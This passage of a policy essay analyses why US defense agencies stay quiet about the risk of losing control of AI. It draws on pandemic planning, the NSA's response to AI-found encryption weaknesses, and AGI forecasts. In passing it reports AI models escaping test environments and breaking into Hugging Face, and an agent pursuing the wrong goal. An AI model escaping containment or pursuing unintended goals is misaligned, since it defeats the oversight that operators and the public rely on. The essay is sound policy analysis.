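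Defense institutions were much quieter about pandemics, though they knew of the risk. Planners at Northern Command, which defends the United States itself, wrote in a 2017 plan that a new respiratory disease was the most likely and significant pandemic threat, and they expected shortages of ventilators. The public saw the plan only when The Nation published it in April 2020. The intelligence agencies did warn openly in January 2019 that the world remained vulnerable to a pandemic that could cause "massive rates of death and disability", but the warning was one passage in a long list of threats, and the agencies did not ask for a defense program in it.

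The Pentagon's own spending on pandemics was small. It has long paid for medical research to protect troops and for a program that helps other countries secure dangerous pathogens and detect outbreaks. In February 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut that program from about $200 million a year to about $130 million. A few months later, after others had declared the emergency and found the money, the military became very useful to the response, with an Army general running the logistics of Operation Warp Speed, the government's crash program to make and deliver vaccines.

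After COVID-19, no military service became a leading advocate for pandemic defense. The Pentagon published its first biodefense review in 2023, under Biden, and set up a council to coordinate the work. The council is more like the AI Futures Steering Committee than Cyber Command. Even a disaster that kills more than a million Americans apparently doesn't always lead the military to take charge of a threat when a civilian department already has the job. Officials who leave the risk of losing control of AI to civilians are leaving it to the Commerce Department's small testing center, which has far less money and authority than the health agencies had.

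Pandemics and early cyber threats have the same total in the table, so some factor outside it must explain why officials talked so differently about them. The most likely one is that hackers work for an enemy the United States can identify, spy on and retaliate against, which is not true of a virus. An AI system that has escaped control is more like a virus in this respect, unless it escaped from a Chinese laboratory, in which case officials could treat China as the enemy.

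### The NSA and the weak encryption

All these comparisons involve different decades and different technologies. Comparing two AI dangers from the same year avoids that problem. In summer 2026, companies reported that their models had escaped from test environments. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were privately telling the NSA around the same time that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption.

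Encryption protects bank transfers and state secrets using mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies have not published the details, but they say the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different problems and are meant to resist quantum computers. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

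The NSA's response was unusually strong. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, adds that Google paused too, in November, and that Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company complied, and the joint statement does not mention a pause. The NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography research, and a right to see important findings first.

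In public the agency was more measured. On December 2 it told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. But the same day, it and two other government offices said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agency called for speed partly because of older concerns. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, presumably to read later, and some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure in future (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

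A mathematician who studies cryptography called the US warning "quite rare" in an interview (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell sharply. Experts then urged calm and saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). By the end of the week, officials and the tech companies were working together to reassure people (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). An agency trying to inflate the threat would hardly have helped calm the panic.

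The warning may even have hurt the NSA, which reads foreign secrets as well as protecting American ones, because foreign governments can also replace weak encryption once they hear about it. But the NSA could also gain the authority to see the companies' findings first, which would help with both jobs. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and largely failed. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the new effort would fail too, because foreign companies could do the same research. One source said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If those estimates also hold for cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead.

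### Whether owners warn first

The contrast between the encryption case and the escaped models supports the ownership explanation. Private companies built the technology in both cases and reported both dangers in the same year. The NSA already had the mission, staff and budget to deal with encryption, and it acted within months. No defense agency had all three for loss of control, and none publicly warned about it with similar urgency.

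Another possible explanation for the contrast is that the NSA responded to the better evidence, as an honest agency should. A mathematician can check a weakness in an encryption method and estimate what it would cost to exploit, but nobody can say with similar precision what an escaped model implies about future systems. If companies produced equally solid evidence about loss of control and the defense agencies still said nothing, that would count against this explanation.

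Here too, the companies found the weaknesses and reported them months before the NSA's public warning. Emil Michael's warning about Mythos in spring 2026 also followed Anthropic's. In both cases, ownership helps predict which company warnings officials will repeat and act on, but not who will notice the danger.

The best counterexample is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for civilian use. Its responsibility for dealing with the problem is at least as clear as the NSA's, but Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that it said very little. NIST (2026) posted one short statement late on December 3, which named no algorithms and gave no technical details. Soghoian, who notes that many cryptographers distrust the NSA, still found it a more useful source of technical information than NIST.

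An agency can be responsible for dealing with a threat and still prefer not to discuss it. NIST may have kept quiet because the people who know the details have, as Soghoian understands it, promised to keep them secret, or because a standards body loses credibility when it casts doubt on standards that people still use. The second reason would resemble the CDAO's reluctance to warn about its own AI tools.

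An owner may also be able to act more quietly. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It's not clear why officials keep this oversight quiet, and some of their decisions could have concerned loss of control. The NSA apparently got three of the world's most powerful companies to stop a line of research by asking them, without needing a frightened Congress as the Air Force did in 1960 to get its missiles.

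## Whether the silence shows that the risk is small

Perhaps defense agencies have looked at AGI, found the danger minor and therefore kept quiet. Someone could argue for this as follows:

- Defense agencies exaggerate threats.
- They have not raised the alarm about AGI.
- AGI is therefore probably not a grave threat.

If defense agencies exaggerate threats in general, their silence about artificial general intelligence suggests that the risk is small. It doesn't suggest this if, as Friedman believes, they exaggerate only the threats that suit them. Similarly, if a nervous neighbor who hears burglars every week hears none tonight, there are probably no burglars, but there could still be a gas leak if the neighbor listens only for burglars.

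### How much the silence can prove

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that AGI poses a serious risk. (All the figures in this example are illustrations.) If agencies exaggerate threats in general, they would rarely miss a serious one. Say there is a 10 percent chance that they would stay silent about a serious risk and a 50 percent chance that they would stay silent about a minor one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives the chance that the risk is serious:

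(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.03 / 0.38, or about 8 percent.

Now suppose that agencies warn only about threats that suit them, and that AGI does not. They would probably stay silent either way, with a chance of 90 percent if the risk is serious and 95 percent if it is minor:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.27 / 0.935, or about 29 percent.

In the second case, this person has learned almost nothing from the silence. How much the silence should change the estimate depends on the ratio between the chance of silence if the risk is serious and the chance if it is minor. Agencies that warned about nearly everything would therefore be a poor guide too. If they stayed silent about 5 percent of serious risks and 10 percent of minor ones, their silence would be startling, but it would lower the estimate only to about 18 percent. The argument works only if the agencies exaggerate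 a great deal and can still tell large dangers from small ones.

Someone who initially thought the general and selective accounts equally likely should end up at about 23 percent. That is closer to the selective account's figure, because silence is more likely if that account is right.

Past cases also favor the selective account. Defense institutions said little about pandemics before 2020, and it was a serious mistake to find that reassuring. Silence is better evidence when it comes from an agency whose job is to watch for the danger. If the NSA had studied the AI companies' work on encryption and done nothing, the weaknesses would probably have been minor. No agency has the job of watching for loss of control. Silence is also only an indirect sign of what officials think, whereas many of the practitioners surveyed in 2026 said directly that they took loss of control seriously.

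### The case that the agencies are right

The agencies may have judged the risk correctly even if their silence doesn't prove it. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, uses "AGI" to mean a single system that exceeds human ability in every area of thought.

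The main reason is that computers "don't give a damn," a phrase Lindsay borrows from the philosopher John Haugeland. Sensors can observe a battlefield, automated weapons can strike quickly, and AI can fill in missing data with statistical predictions. But somebody still has to decide what a war is for and what is worth dying for, and Lindsay thinks this judgment remains as human as it was in the Bronze Age. The more armies automate, the more they will depend on people to make these judgments.

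Lindsay also argues that AGI forecasts serve the interests of those who spread them. These include AI companies, as well as defense contractors and acquisition offices, which can point to a possible Chinese or Russian victory in the race to superintelligence when they want to sell AI weapons. If Lindsay is right about the acquisition offices, their silence is more reassuring than it first seems, because they had a motive to exaggerate the threat from AGI and did not. But Stanley had a network of computing centers to sell and still never mentioned AGI, so the motive may be weaker than Lindsay thinks.

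Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn took a more moderate position in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, which Foreign Affairs published in September 2025. They don't rule out AGI, but they object to building policy around it. Researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as winning the supposed race. Horowitz and Kahn expect AI to spread as electricity did. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes didn't get power outlets until many years later. No single company or country captured the market.

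A country that races to build AGI could therefore have the world's best models and still fall behind a rival that makes better use of ordinary ones. China's government wants AI in widespread use across the country's industries by 2027. The Pentagon's current approach is close to what Horowitz and Kahn recommend. They want the US government to train its staff, modernize its data systems and spend billions of dollars on buying AI, especially for the Pentagon.

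In the essay, Lindsay worries about commanders who trust automated systems too much, long wars that AI fails to win, and officers who can no longer think without it. An order to deploy new models within 30 days makes excessive trust more likely. Someone who agreed with Lindsay would approve of the Pentagon's silence about AGI but not of how quickly it is deploying AI.

### The 2025 claims in December 2026

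Some of these claims now look outdated. Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the best models still had many of the problems of 2022, including shallow reasoning. But in September 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The podcaster Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that this took 88 hours. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that a December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve such a problem, and their median estimate was about 2054. AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026.

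Other claims have held up better. Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. The latest models can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot replace Patel's video editor, partly because they do not learn on the job as a person would. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful new mathematical questions in addition to answering old ones. Todd finds that AI has had no large effects on employment or economic output so far, as Horowitz and Kahn would have expected. Nobody has built AGI in Lindsay's sense.

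The comparison with electricity is weaker than it looks, though, because AI, unlike electricity, can do research to improve itself. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. In 2025 Lindsay called taking people out of AI development entirely "a big if". People are still involved, but removing them now looks much more plausible.

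Slow adoption also offers little protection against loss of control. OpenAI was only testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, so it made no difference how quickly businesses and armies were adopting AI.

Lindsay's point that machines don't care doesn't count against this danger either. The AI agent that learned to run to the right instead of finding the coin cared about nothing, and it still pursued the wrong goal. Many people who fear loss of control worry about this kind of indifference.

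Lindsay was particularly dismissive of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027, calling it speculative science fiction full of dubious assumptions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the speed they predicted, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent. They were grading their own scenario, but some of the numbers are easy to check. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario was too fast on most measures and too slow on revenue, but its record is respectable, and better than Lindsay's dismissal would suggest.

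### Forecasts since the METR estimate

In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and attributed most of the speedup to AI itself. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Patel, who earlier in the year thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, now expects it by 2030.

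Not everyone agrees. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation of work only around 2040, according to the introduction to his debate with Daniel Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, is far more worried, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

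| Forecaster | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsay, November 2025 | One system exceeds people in all areas by 2041 | About zero |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI becomes more competent than any human expert before 2029 | About 20 percent |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | More than 50 percent |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | 35 to 65 percent, without a slowdown |
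| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence could overthrow the government within a year | One in three, without a slowdown |

The forecasters are predicting different events, and people who publish such forecasts are not a random sample of experts. But even Erdil, the doubter in the debate, puts the chance at one in five. He and Kokotajlo agreed that either of their probabilities is high enough that society needs a serious plan. Armed forces regularly prepare for wars that they consider less likely than one in five.

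Pentagon officials almost certainly noticed the change. Defense One, which many of them read, covered it on November 19 in Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), with a headline that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. If the agencies had stayed quiet because of a careful estimate, they should have revised it as progress sped up. The JASON scientists gave slow progress as their reason in 2017, but that reason no longer applies, and neither Stanley's testimony nor Hegseth's strategy gives another.

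### The cost of acting on vague forecasts

Officials have good reason not to base policy on forecasts that change in less time than it takes to build a warship. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by November as much as the group now infers from METR's report.

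In *Stop Obsessing Over AGI*, a commentary from the summer of 2025, CNAS praised the White House for leaving AGI out of its AI Action Plan, arguing that the term is irrelevant to the main policy questions. Policies based on the expectation of AGI can also do harm. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes American restrictions on technology for China as a high-stakes bet that the United States will be first to reach AI that improves itself. If AGI comes late or gives no lasting lead, the country will have accepted the drawbacks of the restrictions for little benefit. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin warns that developing AI as fast as possible while denying China as many chips as possible could do far more harm than the threat this approach is meant to address.

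However, these are mostly drawbacks of racing to build AGI. They count against the "Manhattan Project-like program" that a congressional commission proposed, but hardly against testing whether AI systems obey their operators. An office of 200 testing specialists would cost $80 million a year, and it would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 125,000. A forecast that is far too vague to justify a trade war can still justify that office.

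The vagueness is not reassuring in itself either. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another CNAS commentary, argues that nobody knows whether AGI is possible or whether people could control it. An official who accepts this has no basis for saying that the risk is small.

### Politics, careers, ridicule and secrecy

Several other explanations for the silence need none of the four barriers, and they don't require the risk to be small.

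Defense officials may be quiet because they are following their political leaders. One of President Trump's first acts on returning to office was an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* recounts, and Vice President JD Vance soon repeated the message at a summit in Paris. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Vance was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

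If politics explains the silence, all agencies should be about equally silent, and they should speak up when their leaders change their minds. If the cause is organizational, agencies should differ under the same president, and the silence should outlast a change of policy. The intelligence agencies also said little about loss of control under President Biden, which favors the organizational explanation. The next year will be a better test, because the president's own task force has asked for a study of control over AI models, and officials can now raise the subject without defying the White House. If the services still avoid it a year from now, politics will be a weak explanation. Senators could also ask generals for their personal opinions, which senior officers promise at their confirmation hearings to give even when they disagree with the administration.

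**Short tenures and planning periods.** Political appointees often leave within two or three years, officers change posts about as often, and the Pentagon plans its spending five years ahead. In 2024, an official who expected AGI in 2032 could leave the problem to a successor. But officials with equally short tenures warn about missiles that will not exist until 2035. They can do so because permanent organizations keep the missile threat on the agenda as people come and go, so this explanation depends on the organizational account.

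If the short planning period has kept agencies quiet about AGI, that obstacle should now be disappearing, because the plan that accompanies the fiscal 2028 budget will run to 2032, the median year in which the surveyed practitioners expect AGI. If short tenures also matter, career civil servants, who stay for decades, should have been more outspoken than appointees. If the new plan omits AGI and civil servants have been as quiet as appointees, short planning periods and short tenures are probably not the cause.

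Fear of ridicule may have kept ambitious officers quiet. Zweibelson writes that until recently military experts could "chortle and snort" while AI futurists were turned away. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that skeptical colleagues used to say they would panic once AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson complains that people keep inventing new reasons not to reconsider.

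People who fear ridicule should speak more freely in anonymous surveys and after they retire. The practitioner survey and Shanahan's foreword fit this prediction, but they also fit the organizational account, since retired officers have no programs to protect. Giving military personnel a respectable way to report problems would help distinguish the two explanations. In 2021 the director of national intelligence published a review of 144 sightings of unidentified objects, mostly by military pilots, and noted that stigma had discouraged reporting. Most of the reports came from the previous two years, after the Navy had created a formal way to file them. If a similar channel for AI systems that ignore orders quickly drew many reports, ridicule would have been an important cause of the silence. The organizational account predicts that the services would be slow to create the channel at all.

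**Secrecy.** The agencies may be alarmed but keeping it secret, in which case the argument from silence wrongly assumes that they are not alarmed. If they hide 60 percent of their alarms about AI, the chance of public silence in the example with general exaggeration rises from 10 to 64 percent if the risk is serious, and from 50 to 80 percent if it is minor. The estimated probability that the risk is serious then falls from 30 percent to about 26 percent, rather than to 8 percent.

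If agencies were secretly alarmed, their actions should still show it. When the NSA worried about encryption, it asked companies to stop their research, and reporters found out within months. A Pentagon that secretly feared losing control of its AI would probably not rush models into use within 30 days or let a board waive testing requirements. The unclassified part of the steering committee's report could provide further evidence. Secrecy will look more plausible if the report mentions large classified programs on human control of AI, and the organizational account will look more plausible if the report shows that the committee barely met.

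### What incentives cannot prove

Lindsay calls much of the talk about AGI "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech meant to persuade without regard for the truth. Somebody who doesn't care about the truth can still happen to be right. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that said "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. Suppose Wang was 90 percent likely to say this whether or not China was a serious rival. The advertisement would then be no evidence of a serious rivalry, but Wang's motive would be no evidence against one, so readers should keep their earlier estimate of how likely it is.

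Skeptics have interests too. Scholars who study how slowly armies change would lose some authority if AI changed everything in three years, and officials who buy AI would rather not hear that it might be uncontrollable. But these interests don't make them wrong. During the missile gap debate, the Army and the Air Force each had an interest in their own estimate of Soviet missiles, yet the Army's low estimate was much closer to the truth than the Air Force's high one.

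Todd's comparison of AI forecasts suggests that it is risky to judge a forecast by the forecaster's motives. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had no obvious reason to play down AI, but they underestimated its progress more than the experts did. The heads of AI companies had the strongest reasons to exaggerate, but they were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. These forecasts were about what AI can do, however, and company leaders could be right about that but wrong about how dangerous it is.

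For the same reason, people who fear AGI cannot use the Pentagon's interests to show that it is hiding or ignoring a grave danger. If the organizational account is right, the Pentagon would have said little about loss of control whether the risk was large or small.
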